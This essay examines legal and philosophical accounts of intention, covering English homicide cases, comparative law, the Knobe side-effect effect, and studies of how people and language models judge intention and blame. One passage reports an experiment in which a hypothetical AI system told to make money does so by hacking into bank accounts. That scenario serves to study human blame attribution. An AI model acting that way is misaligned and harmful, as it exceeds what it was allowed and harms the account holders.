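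The Court of Appeal answered this in *R v Nedrick* (1986), where the facts were much like those in *Hyam*. Nedrick poured paraffin through the front door of a house and set it alight, and a child died. Lord Lane drafted a direction for the rare cases where it is not enough to tell the jury to decide whether the defendant intended to kill or seriously injure. It allows a jury to infer intention only if they are sure that the defendant's act made death or serious injury "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" and that he realised this.

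Woollin, the defendant in the 1998 case, lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution did not claim that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge first gave Lord Lane's direction from *Nedrick*, but the next morning he told the jury that it could find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The jury convicted him of murder, but the House of Lords reduced the conviction to manslaughter because a defendant who foresees only a substantial risk is reckless. It approved the *Nedrick* direction but changed "infer" to "find".

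Duff's test is hard to apply to Woollin, because a man who throws a baby in a rage may have no plan that could succeed or fail. It suits the insurance bomber much better. The virtual certainty test does not require a plan, so a jury can use it in both cases, although it may be hard to tell how much an angry man realised when he acted.

### Bombs that might not kill

Suppose a terrorist plants a bomb and gives a warning so that people can leave the building, but a member of the bomb disposal team dies trying to defuse it. Lord Steyn admitted that this might not be murder under his test, since the terrorist may not have foreseen the death as virtually certain. But he did not find this troubling, because a judge can still give a life sentence for manslaughter. He quoted Lord Lane's warning that a rule designed for terrorists would cause injustice in other cases.

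The insurance bomber case can raise a similar difficulty. Suppose the bomber has built a poor bomb and thinks it has only a one in three chance of exploding. It explodes and kills everyone on board. When he planted it he thought it would probably kill no one, so a jury that took the direction literally could not find that he intended the deaths. It seems odd that he could escape a murder conviction because he thought his bomb was unreliable, when he had no hope of getting the money without killing people.

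In 1993 the Law Commission proposed a definition that avoids this result, though Parliament has not adopted it. Under it, a person would intend even an unwanted result that he knows would occur in the ordinary course of events *if he succeeded* in his purpose. The bad bomb-maker knows that the passengers will die if he destroys the aircraft, so he would intend their deaths. The terrorist's case is different because he could achieve everything he wanted without killing the bomb disposal expert. This definition seems better than the wording in *Nedrick*, and it is closer to the reason for treating the bomber as a murderer.

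### Intention, or only evidence of it?

English law has not settled whether a jury *must* find that the bomber intended the deaths once it is sure he foresaw them as virtually certain. Lord Steyn's statement in *Woollin* that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result" suggests that it must. But under the direction he approved, jurors cannot find intention *unless* the defendant foresaw a virtual certainty, which makes such foresight necessary but not sufficient.

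The earlier cases do not settle the question either. A later commentary, *Woollin: more on foresight and all that*, reads *Moloney* as deciding that foresight is normally only evidence of intention, but that a result foreseen as morally certain counts as intentional. Williams likewise thought Lord Bridge should have said that foresight of certainty *is* intention in law, not that it helps to establish intention.

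In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the defendants threw a student off a bridge into a river after he had told them he could not swim, and he drowned. The trial judge told the jury that it had to find intention if the defendants had foreseen his death as virtually certain. The defendants argued on appeal that this turned a rule of evidence into a rule of law. The Court of Appeal agreed that the judge had gone too far but upheld their convictions. A case note by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association reports the court's view that the law had "not yet reached" a definition of intention in terms of virtual certainty.

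The insurance bomber's foresight cannot be evidence that he was trying to kill the passengers, because everyone agrees that he wasn't, and it is hard to see what else it could be evidence of. If jurors take "intention" to mean purpose, and treat his foresight only as evidence of his purpose, they should find him not guilty of murder. In *R v MD* (2004), as LCCSA's 2004 note explains, the Court of Appeal described the direction as a way to help the prosecution fill a gap where a defendant killed without a purpose of killing or causing serious injury. If so, the jury seems to be deciding whether a man who knowingly kills in these circumstances should count as intending to kill, rather than looking for a hidden purpose.

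Critics object that juries get no guidance on how to decide this. The Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025) reports that the criminal lawyers Victor Tadros and Andrew Ashworth made this complaint about the 2006 proposal to put the existing test into a statute. Under that proposal, a jury that found foresight of virtual certainty could find intention but did not have to, and the proposal did not explain when the jury should refuse. The Law Commission had called this discretion "the price of avoiding complexity". Tadros, like Duff, preferred a narrow definition of intention, with other states of mind listed separately.

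Foresight is more plausibly evidence of intention when there are accomplices. Suppose two men rob a bank, and one shoots a guard. If the other foresaw that his partner might shoot, his foresight could help to show that shooting was part of their shared plan. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to help or encourage the crime, and that foreseeing it is only evidence of this intention. But the robber's foresight can be evidence because we don't know whether he had such a plan, whereas we have stipulated what the insurance bomber planned.

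### The bomber under other laws

The American Law Institute published its Model Penal Code in 1962 for states to use in drafting their criminal laws. The code separates purpose from knowledge. A person causes a result *purposely* if it is his "conscious object" to cause it, and *knowingly* if he is aware that it is "practically certain" that his conduct will cause it. Killing someone purposely or knowingly is murder. The code also counts reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life.

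Under the Model Penal Code, the insurance bomber is guilty of murder because he kills the passengers knowingly, even though he does not kill them purposely. A court does not have to decide whether he intended their deaths. If a mechanic finds the bomb before it goes off, the bomber is still guilty of attempted murder, because believing that his act would kill is enough for an attempt. But a person who helps someone else commit a crime must generally have the purpose of promoting it. The code can make this distinction because it uses the terms "purposely" and "knowingly" where English law uses only "intention".

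German law has a wider concept of intention, *Vorsatz*. It covers a person who aims at a death, one who knows that he will cause it, and one who thinks it possible and accepts it (*dolus eventualis*). The bomber therefore intends the deaths, and because he kills for greed, his crime is *Mord*, the German offence of murder. He intends the deaths even if the bomb probably won't explode, provided he takes the danger seriously and accepts it.

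It is hard to tell when someone accepts a death and when he only takes a foolish risk. In 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the murder conviction of a man who had raced another driver through central Berlin at night, ignored red lights and killed a motorist. He had not been trying to hit anyone, and a crash could have killed him too. The judges still accepted the finding that he had resigned himself to a fatal collision. An English court would probably have called this recklessness.

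Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if he "means to cause" it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Lord Steyn remarked that similar words in an English draft code were very close to virtual certainty. In 2014, the court's appeals judges interpreted the Article 30 phrase to mean virtual certainty in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. The court tries crimes such as genocide and war crimes, so it would not normally try a bombing for insurance money, but the bomber meets its definition of intent.

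| Rule | The bomber is sure the bomb will explode | The bomber thinks it has one chance in three of exploding, and it does |
|---|---|---|
| English law | The jury may find that he intended the deaths, which makes him guilty of murder | On the wording of the direction, no intention to kill; manslaughter |
| Model Penal Code | He kills knowingly; murder | He does not kill knowingly, but it is murder if he shows extreme indifference to life |
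| German law | He intends the deaths because he knows he will cause them | He intends the deaths if he accepts them |
| Rome Statute, Article 30 | He intends the deaths | He does not intend the deaths, on the court's reading |

The Rome Statute also draws something like Bratman's contrast between the two pilots. It is a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. It is a separate crime to attack a military target knowing that the attack will kill civilians, but only if their deaths would be clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Both pilots may count as intending the children's deaths under Article 30, but only Terror Bomber directs his attack against the children.

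### The broadcaster and the soldier

A wide definition of intention seems right for the insurance bomber, who had no excuse. It creates problems when someone knowingly causes a forbidden result but seems to have had a justification, or at least an excuse.

Steane, a British actor living in Germany, read the news on German radio early in the Second World War. German officials had beaten him, and he said he feared they would send his wife and children to a concentration camp if he refused. After the war, a jury convicted him of doing acts likely to assist the enemy *with intent* to assist the enemy. In *R v Steane* (1947), the Court of Criminal Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury should have considered whether he had acted only to save his family.

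Duff's test appears to support the court. If the broadcasts had been useless to Germany, Steane's family would have been just as safe, as long as the officials were satisfied. But one could argue that reading the enemy's news *is* assisting the enemy, so Steane assisted the enemy as a means of protecting his family. He would then be like the man Anscombe's poisoner hires to pump poisoned water.

Even if the court was right about Steane's intention, that does not seem to be why he deserved to go free. Suppose another actor makes the same broadcasts for a good salary. He would be equally happy if they did Germany no good, so he has no more intention of assisting the enemy than Steane had. But few people would want to acquit him. Steane differs from him because his family was threatened, and the law has a defence, duress, for people who act under threats. Williams thought there was clearly enough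 evidence of duress for the jury to consider it. The court had wrongly put the burden of proving duress on Steane, and so decided the case on intention.

Williams believed that judges sometimes deny that a defendant intended a result because they want to acquit him and see no other way. His other example is a soldier in Northern Ireland who shouted "Halt", then fired his rifle at a fleeing suspect less than twenty yards away and killed him. Lord Diplock approved a finding that the soldier might have acted by instinct, without foreseeing that he would do more than stop the man's escape. Williams found this hard to believe. He thought the proper question was whether the shooting was justified, but that judges might find it politically difficult to answer.

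Both examples support a clear definition of intention, with separate defences for people who had a good reason. But this works only if those defences are adequate. English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder, so the bomber could not plead it even if he planted the bomb because someone threatened his children. A jury that may refuse to find intention can show mercy when no defence is available. It can also refuse for a bad reason, and it does not have to explain its decision.

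### The conjoined twins

In 2000, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether surgeons could lawfully separate newborn conjoined twins, whom it called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so Jodie's heart pumped blood for both girls through a shared major artery. Doctors expected the strain to kill them both within months. If the surgeons separated them, Jodie would probably live, but Mary would die within minutes. The parents, devout Catholics, refused consent because they did not think they could choose to kill one daughter to save the other.

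By Duff's test, the surgeons did not intend to kill Mary. They needed to give Jodie a body and a blood supply of her own, and if Mary had survived, the operation would have gone better than anyone had hoped. But they were as certain that she would die as the insurance bomber is that his passengers will.

The three judges in *Re A* all held that the operation would be lawful, but for different reasons. Lord Justice Ward applied *Woollin* and concluded that the surgeons would intend Mary's death. He thought they could still come to Jodie's defence, because Mary was slowly killing her by drawing on her blood supply. Lord Justice Brooke agreed that they would intend Mary's death, but relied on *necessity*, a defence for someone who breaks the law to prevent a greater evil. Lord Justice Robert Walker did not think that killing Mary would be the purpose or intention of the operation.

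Ward also discussed the doctrine of double effect. He could see how it applied when a doctor gives a patient a painkiller that may shorten her life, but not when treating one patient kills another. The doctrine itself has no such limit, since Bratman's Strategic Bomber harms one group of people to benefit another. But Ward was right that calling Mary's death a side effect does not explain why Jodie's interests justify the surgeons in imposing it on her.

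Brooke faced a difficult precedent in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), where two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy to stay alive, and the court held that necessity was no defence to murder. He distinguished the case partly because the sailors had chosen the weakest person in the boat as their victim, whereas Mary's condition had already marked her out for death. His approach has the advantage of giving the surgeons' reason for operating. Robert Walker's account of the surgeons' purpose is more natural, but the bomber could say the same about his own purpose, so that account cannot be enough to clear the surgeons.

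The surgeons separated the twins that November. Mary died, and Jodie survived.

### Pain relief for the dying

In 1957, prosecutors accused John Bodkin Adams, a family doctor in Eastbourne, of murdering an elderly patient with morphine and heroin. The judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that a doctor may do what is "proper and necessary" to relieve pain, even if this incidentally shortens the patient's life. He also said that doctors had no special defence, and that shortening a life by weeks was as much murder as shortening it by years. The jury acquitted Adams.

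Lawyers often treat *R v Adams* as an example of double effect, but Devlin also relied on common sense about causes. He thought that if a doctor gives proper treatment to someone dying of cancer, people would say that the cancer killed her. This is a little strained if the drug brings her death forward.

Most doctors do not need this argument under the modern test, because a doctor who thinks that morphine *may* shorten a patient's life does not foresee a virtual certainty. Bentham's threshold of likelihood would include more of them, which is another reason to prefer Williams's. The difficult case is a doctor who is certain that only a fatal dose will relieve the pain. If foresight of certainty is intention, he intends to kill and needs a defence. If it only allows a jury to find intention, the jury can treat him differently from the insurance bomber, but there is no stated legal reason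 why it should.

The United States Supreme Court relied on purpose in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997). Doctors challenging New York's law against assisting suicide argued that it treated similar patients unequally, because some could hasten their deaths by refusing life support but others could not do so by taking lethal drugs. The court disagreed. Chief Justice Rehnquist said that a doctor who gives strong painkillers may intend only to ease pain, even if the drugs hasten death, whereas a doctor who assists a suicide must intend that the patient die. He noted that the law distinguishes acts done "because of" a result from acts done "in spite of" it. Duff draws a similar distinction when he says that Barrett exploded his bomb despite the deaths.

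Rehnquist was too confident about the doctor who assists a suicide. She may prescribe the drugs so that a frightened patient feels in control, and hope that he never takes them. If he dies of his illness with the bottle unopened, she has not failed. The court also had to decide only whether New York could reasonably treat these doctors differently, not whether a doctor who knows that a painkiller will kill is guilty of homicide. Under the Model Penal Code, that doctor causes the death knowingly, whatever her purpose.

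Such cases appear to be rare, since properly dosed opioids seldom suppress breathing. Doctors can increase the dose gradually until the pain eases, and patients who take opioids for some time become tolerant to their effect on breathing. In 2000, the palliative care doctors Andrew Thorns and Nigel Sykes reviewed the records of 238 patients who had died in a palliative care unit. Patients whose doses had gone up near the end died no sooner than those whose doses had not. Doctors had chosen the doses to suit the patients, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, but it counts against the common belief that relieving pain usually hastens death.

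If ordinary doses control pain safely, a patient's death after a huge dose is more suspicious, because the doctor has to explain why he gave so much more. A doctor who gives a drug that does not relieve pain at all also has to explain why. In 1992, a jury convicted the doctor Nigel Cox of attempted murder because he had injected a dying patient with potassium chloride, which stops the heart. He acted out of compassion, but the drug could end her pain only by killing her.

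### The review of homicide law

The Law Commission began a new review of homicide in December 2024, and in June 2026 it proposed dividing murder into two offences. According to its *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026), *first-degree murder* would require an intention to kill and carry a mandatory life sentence. *Second-degree murder* would require an intention to cause serious injury, and the judge could choose a shorter sentence. Manslaughter would include *reckless manslaughter*, for a defendant who knowingly and unreasonably took a risk of death or serious injury.

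None of the summary's twenty-two questions is about how the law should define intention, but the proposals would make the definition more important. The current direction refers to death or serious injury together, because an intention to cause either is enough for murder. Under the new scheme, judges would have to separate them. If Woollin had been virtually certain of seriously injuring his son but had not foreseen the child's death, he could be guilty of second-degree but not first-degree murder.

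The insurance bomber could fall into either the highest category or the lowest. If the jury finds that he intended the deaths he foresaw, he is guilty of first-degree murder and must receive a life sentence. If the jury may still refuse to find this, and does, he would apparently be guilty only of reckless manslaughter. The three categories are meant to match verdicts more closely to blame, so it would be strange to leave this choice to juries without explaining how to make it.

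The Law Commission also provisionally rejects a separate offence for mercy killing, because people who kill out of compassion still intend to kill. According to its *Law of homicide* page, the consultation on offences closed on 30 September 2026. The Commission expects to publish proposals on defences and sentencing in summer 2027 and a final report in 2028. The government will then decide whether to change the law.

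## The chairman and the environment: how people judge side effects

In most English murder trials, the judge leaves jurors to apply the ordinary meaning of "intention" without defining it. Philosophers also appeal to ordinary meaning. Bratman, for example, claims that most of us would say the runner intentionally wears down her heirloom shoes. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) tested what people actually say by asking visitors to a public park in Manhattan.

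### Harming and helping

In Knobe's story, the vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment as expected. Knobe gave this story to some of his 78 participants and the same story with "help" in place of "harm" to the others.

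Most of the people who read that the programme harmed the environment (82%) said the chairman harmed it intentionally, but only 23% of those who read that the programme helped said he helped the environment intentionally.

The effect on the environment is a side effect in both stories, because the chairman would have got everything he wanted if the programme had made money and left the environment as it was. He is also equally indifferent to the environment in both. People therefore seem to answer differently only because harming the environment is bad and helping it is good.

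Knobe tested whether this was limited to companies and pollution by telling 42 other people about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill to control it and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the move puts them in the enemy's line of fire and some of them die. Of the people who read this version, 77% said he put the soldiers there intentionally. In the other version, the move takes them out of the line of fire and saves them, and only 30% said he did this intentionally.

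Participants also rated how much blame or praise the chairman or lieutenant deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and people who gave higher ratings were more likely to say that he had acted intentionally. Psychologists call the difference between the harm and help answers the *side-effect effect*, or the *Knobe effect*. The philosopher Alfred Mele had held that nobody ever brings about a side effect intentionally, but he withdrew the claim after seeing an early version of Knobe's paper.

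Gilbert Harman had described a similar case in 1976. A sniper shoots at a soldier, knowing the shot will alert the enemy to his presence. Harman held that the sniper alerts the enemy intentionally, because the sniper thinks the gain is worth the risk, but certainly does not intend to alert them. Knobe also credits Harman with the idea that our attitude to a side effect can influence whether we call it intentional.

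### "Intentionally" and "his intention"

The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman pointed out that Knobe had not asked whether the chairman had an *intention* to harm the environment. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe therefore gave the two stories to 63 more people. He asked some whether the chairman harmed or helped the environment intentionally, and others whether it was his intention to do so.

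| Question | Said yes, harm story | Said yes, help story |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chairman do it intentionally? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his intention to do it? | 29% | 0% |

Most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but deny that harming it was his intention. This is Bratman's distinction between intending something and doing it intentionally, and it counts against the Simple View, at least as an account of how people talk.

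It also matters to anyone who treats "he did it intentionally" as evidence of what someone intended. On the broad view, the chairman intends every side effect he foresees, including the good ones, yet nobody in Knobe's sample said that it was his intention to help. The survey is therefore weaker support for the broad view than it might seem from the 87% of people who said that he harmed the environment intentionally.

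Psychologists sometimes overlook the difference between intending a side effect and bringing it about intentionally. *The Dual Process model*, which examines how mental load affects these judgments, describes the usual answer to the harm story as intuitive but not logical, because the person did not intend the side effect. But the answer is illogical only if the Simple View is true.

Knobe's figures do not rule out an effect of blame on people's judgments about intention, because only about sixteen people answered each question and 29% is still more than none. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* reports other studies in which, when the outcome was harmful, people were more likely to say that the chairman intended it. They were also more likely to say that he *knew* about it, although the vice-president tells him in both stories.

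### From Germany to Samoa

Many researchers have repeated Knobe's experiment, but usually with people who were easy to recruit. Knobe and Arudra Burra, for instance, tested the effect in Hindi on members of South Asian student clubs at Princeton and Yale. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, used a random sample of 2,295 people living in Germany. In the harm story, 90.5% said the chairman acted intentionally, compared with 7.5% in the help story, an even larger difference than Knobe had found.

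The effect was weaker among first-generation immigrants and people who belonged to a religious community, and stronger among managers. Personality made no clear difference. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues estimate that among women born in Germany who are managers and have no religious affiliation, 97% would call the harm intentional and 1% would call the help intentional. Among religious men who are first-generation immigrants with young children, they estimate 71% and 43%. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

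The German respondents also rated blame on a scale from 1 to 6. Those who said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally gave him an average of 5.3, but even those who said he did not gave him 3.7. Evidently, many people think he is to blame for the harm even if he didn't cause it intentionally.

Erin Robbins, Jason Shepard and Philippe Rochat tested adults from eight cultures and reported in 2017 that the effect was much less general than earlier studies suggested. In rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu, people were more likely to call the good side effect intentional than the bad one. The researchers suspected that this had to do with how people there see a person of the chairman's rank.

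### Why people answer differently

Knobe thinks moral judgment is part of how we apply the concept of intentional action. His best evidence comes from an experiment that avoids the word "intentionally". We normally say that someone did something *in order to* achieve a goal only if he did it intentionally. If a man trips on his way to the fridge, it sounds wrong to say he tripped in order to get a beer.

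Knobe therefore asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment in order to increase profits. On a scale from -3 ("sounds wrong") to +3 ("sounds right"), the sentence about harming averaged +0.6 and the sentence about helping averaged -1. This suggests that the effect does not depend on one word, although people accepted even the harming sentence only weakly.

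Adams and Steadman thought that people were mainly trying to convey blame. "Did he do it intentionally?" often means "Is he to blame?", so a person who answers "no" seems to excuse the chairman. People might say "yes" to avoid this impression, even if they do not believe that he acted intentionally.

The best evidence for this view comes from a 2021 experiment by Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood. They let people blame the chairman without saying that he had acted intentionally. They asked whether people agreed that he did not *intentionally* harm the environment but did so *knowingly*, and was responsible and to blame. People tended to agree, about as much as others agreed that he did not intentionally help the environment in the help story. We would expect this result if people say he harmed the environment intentionally only in order to blame him.

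In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler suspected that people had agreed with the second half of that sentence and overlooked the first. They asked 67 people to rank four statements that combined the claims about intentional action and blame in every possible way, so participants could blame the chairman whether or not they said he acted intentionally. The statement that he harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame was ranked first by 52%, and the statement that he was to blame but did not harm it intentionally by 21%. When 250 other people rated the statements, the difference was in the same direction but fairly small. These results are a serious problem for Adams and Steadman, because people still said that he acted intentionally when they didn't need to say so to blame him.

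Another of Knobe's experiments is hard to explain on his own view. The head of a company in Nazi Germany makes a change to increase profits, knowing but not caring that it will violate a law designed to identify people for the concentration camps. Most people say that he violated the law intentionally, although they presumably think that violating it was good. When the change instead complies with the law, most say that he did not comply intentionally.

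The philosopher Richard Holton offers an explanation for this. He thinks you intentionally violate a norm if you knowingly do what it forbids, but intentionally comply with it only if it guides what you do. A driver who knowingly exceeds the speed limit breaks it intentionally, but a driver whose car cannot go any faster than the limit does not keep to it intentionally, even if she knows she is keeping to it. Likewise, when the chairman harms the environment, he knowingly violates a norm against doing so, but when he helps it, he is not guided by a norm in favour of helping.

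On Holton's account, it makes no difference whether the norm is moral. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015) provide some support for this in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, where they found that four- and five-year-olds show the effect and that it is not specific to the moral status of the side effect. But Holton's asymmetry follows from what it is to violate a norm and to comply with one, so it should appear wherever people have norms. The results from Samoa and Vanuatu are hard to reconcile with this, unless people there think that the chairman's position gives him a duty to help and that he must have been guided by it.

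In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008), Edouard Machery argues that people see the harm as a drawback the chairman accepts in return for profit, whereas they see no such drawback in the help story. Harman's sniper also accepts a drawback to get what he wants. Machery tested the idea with a story about Joe, who wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version, the cashier tells him that it now comes in a special cup, and in another that it now costs a dollar more. Joe says he doesn't care and buys it. Nearly everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but fewer than half said he got the special cup intentionally. Paying an extra dollar isn't immoral, so moral judgment cannot explain the difference.

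The example is flawed because Joe has to pay the full price to get the smoothie, which arguably makes the extra dollar part of his means rather than a side effect. By contrast, harming the environment is not the chairman's means of making a profit.

Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian tested a case in which the agent saw the side effect as a cost. A city planner approves a scheme to reduce pollution, although he knows it will put people out of work and feels terrible about this. Most participants said that he did not increase unemployment intentionally. This result counts against Machery's explanation, because the planner minds the cost far more than the chairman does. It also shows that people don't always call a bad, foreseen side effect intentional. The chairman's callousness may explain part of the reaction to him.

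Psychologists have also disagreed about whether emotion explains the effect. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* uses behavioural and brain evidence to argue that emotion leads people to call bad side effects intentional, while considering what is statistically normal leads them to deny that good ones are intentional. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* argues that emotion does not explain how moral considerations influence these judgments.

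Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude from the differences between groups in Germany that there is almost certainly no one true explanation. This goes a little too far, since a single cause could affect some people more strongly than others. But none of the simple explanations fits every case, and people may well have more than one reason for saying that the chairman acted intentionally.

### The threat to double effect

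People who accept the doctrine of double effect use intention to help explain why some acts are wrong. They say that the judge may not frame an innocent man partly because he would be aiming at the man's death. If our only reason for saying that the judge intended the death were that we already disapproved of what he did, this explanation would be circular.

This is a good objection to any argument that rests on the word "intentionally". It would be a mistake to argue that the chairman deserves blame because he harmed the environment intentionally, and then to defend that description by saying that nearly everyone accepts it. The objection need not trouble Duff, because he already thinks that we call a side effect intentional partly to hold someone answerable for it.

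But the doctrine is about ends and means, and we can often identify these without deciding whether an act is wrong. Someone who admired the judge for saving the hostages could agree that the judge needed the man to die. So a defender of double effect can accept Knobe's results and still say that they concern a different concept from the one the doctrine uses.

The defender should worry more about cases where it is unclear what the agent's plan includes. When someone says "I only wanted them to seem dead," we feel that this is sophistry, and Pruss treats that feeling as evidence about what the speaker intended. But Knobe's results suggest we may feel this way because we are so appalled by what the speaker did that we refuse to describe it in any way that sounds like an excuse.

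People's judgments about intention do depend on the role the harm plays in the agent's plan. In one experiment in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), people read short stories in which someone causes harm, and rated whether the act was permissible and whether the person intended the harm. They rated the harm as more intended, and the act as less permissible, when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect.

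However, both ratings depended even more on whether the harm was avoidable or would have happened anyway. This seems relevant to how bad the act was, but not obviously to what the person intended. Potholers who blow up a man who was going to drown have the same plan as potholers who blow up a man who was safe. The participants may have let their view of the act influence their view of the person's intentions.

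The same thing could happen in a jury room, where the *Woollin* direction makes foresight a condition of finding intention. If the harming chairman seems more likely than the helping one to have known about the outcome, jurors who find a defendant repulsive may be too quick to conclude that he foresaw the death. Blame could then influence their findings on both foresight and intention, although the judge has told them to settle his intention before deciding whether he is a murderer.

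### A robot in the chairman's place

Researchers have also begun to study how people judge AI systems that cause harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which fifty people read about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On average, participants rated the system's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. They also thought the system had done more than the user to cause the losses.

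This AI system hacks the accounts as a means of making money, whereas the chairman harms the environment as a side effect. The experiment did not ask what the system intended, and people may have blamed it more because it chose the method. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Road Rage Against the Machine*, report a different tendency to blame machines, a bias against driverless cars that people and language models share.

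Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, used a story much closer to Knobe's. Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser to increase the yield, but the fertiliser pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a subcontracting firm, or an artificially intelligent robot that can make its own decisions. Some participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and others that Jarvis did not. In some versions, a dry season makes the pollution severe and many people fall ill, while in others heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody falls ill.

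The 513 participants, all in the United States, judged Jarvis in much the same way whether it was a robot, a human employee or a firm. If the story said that Jarvis knew about the pollution, they agreed that the robot knew, as they did for the employee and the firm. To check whether people meant this only loosely, Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, but participants did not prefer these for the robot. In all three cases, participants tended to deny that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water.

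Blame was a partial exception. When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the firm. Surprisingly, if the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any illness. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are real victims, people look for a human who is responsible. This has not been established, but if it is true, people could believe that a robot knowingly caused harm and still hesitate to blame it.

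Every participant read about a fertiliser that pollutes the water, so the study cannot show whether people would be as reluctant to say that a robot *helped* the environment intentionally as they are to say so of Knobe's chairman.

### Asking language models

Researchers have also asked language models to judge cases like the chairman's. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) compared six models before and after *finetuning*, further training to make a model follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They used eighty short stories, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Each model rated how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10, and did so 283 times for each story.

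| Model | Bad minus good, before finetuning | Bad minus good, after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | -0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | -0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

Before finetuning, the models gave almost the same scores to good and bad side effects. Afterwards, they all gave higher scores to the bad ones. In an earlier study with people, the difference was 3.15, but only 22 people took part and they read only twenty of the stories.

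Raimondi and colleagues conclude that finetuning introduces the effect, although they allow that it may bring out a pattern the models had already learned from human writing. The second possibility seems at least as likely. Before finetuning, the models gave middling scores to nearly everything, as we would expect if they were not really answering the question. A model that cannot yet answer questions properly will not show the effect, even if it has learned the pattern from its training text.

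The researchers could also remove or nearly remove the effect. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a set of numbers to the next. When they replaced the numbers at one middle layer of the finetuned model with those from the same model before finetuning, the difference between bad and good side effects fell to zero in the Llama and Mistral models they tested and to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B.

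The replacement may remove more than one moral bias, because it carries forward everything the earlier model computed up to that layer. The models' average scores on four general tests fell by only about one percentage point, but Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.56 to 0.46, close to its score before finetuning.

The pattern may also not be a bias. If Knobe is right about the ordinary concept of intentional action, a model that labels the harm intentional and the help unintentional applies the concept correctly. All six models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the most capable ones.

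Studies found that older commercial models resembled people less. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), researchers gave Knobe's survey to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 hundreds of times. The model always gave the chairman the most blame possible for harming the environment. In 516 of 520 runs, it also gave him the most praise possible for helping the environment, whereas Knobe's participants gave him very little. The model's answers were so uniform that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis.

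*Procedural Dilemma Generation* tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 on ten of the scenarios that people had rated. The two models' ratings correlated at 0.63 on whether the acts were permissible, but at only 0.30 on whether the agents intended the harm.

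## The dentist's patient and the damaged car: formal definitions for artificial agents

In those experiments, language models judged the intentions of people in stories. Computer scientists have also tried to define what it would mean for an artificial agent to have its own intentions. Unlike English judges, they cannot rely on the ordinary meaning of "intention", because a computer must be able to apply their definition. Definitions from the 1990s mostly used logic, and more recent ones use causal models.

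A formal definition of intention can easily count too many effects as intended. The standard test case is a woman who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt. A good definition should not imply that she intends the pain. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) teach their students that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect, and call this the side effect or "package deal" problem.

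### Choosing a future with pain in it

In *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned Bratman's account of intentions as plans into a logic for artificial agents. They used *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things might turn out. The patient *believes* something if it is true in every world she has not ruled out. She has something as a *goal* if it is true in every world she has chosen. She can choose only from the worlds she has not ruled out, so if she is sure her tooth will not heal overnight, she cannot have its healing overnight as a goal.

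This definition makes the pain one of her goals:

1. In every world she has chosen, the dentist fills her tooth.
2. She believes that a filling will hurt, so she has ruled out every world with a painless filling.
3. She has chosen only from the worlds that remain, so she is in pain in all of them.
4. So she has the pain as a goal.

By the same reasoning, she has tomorrow's sunrise as a goal. A "goal" here is any part of the future she has settled on, whether or not she cares about it. This reasoning resembles the argument that Strategic Bomber intends the whole package he chooses. Cohen and Levesque reply much as Bratman does, by requiring more for an intention than for a choice.

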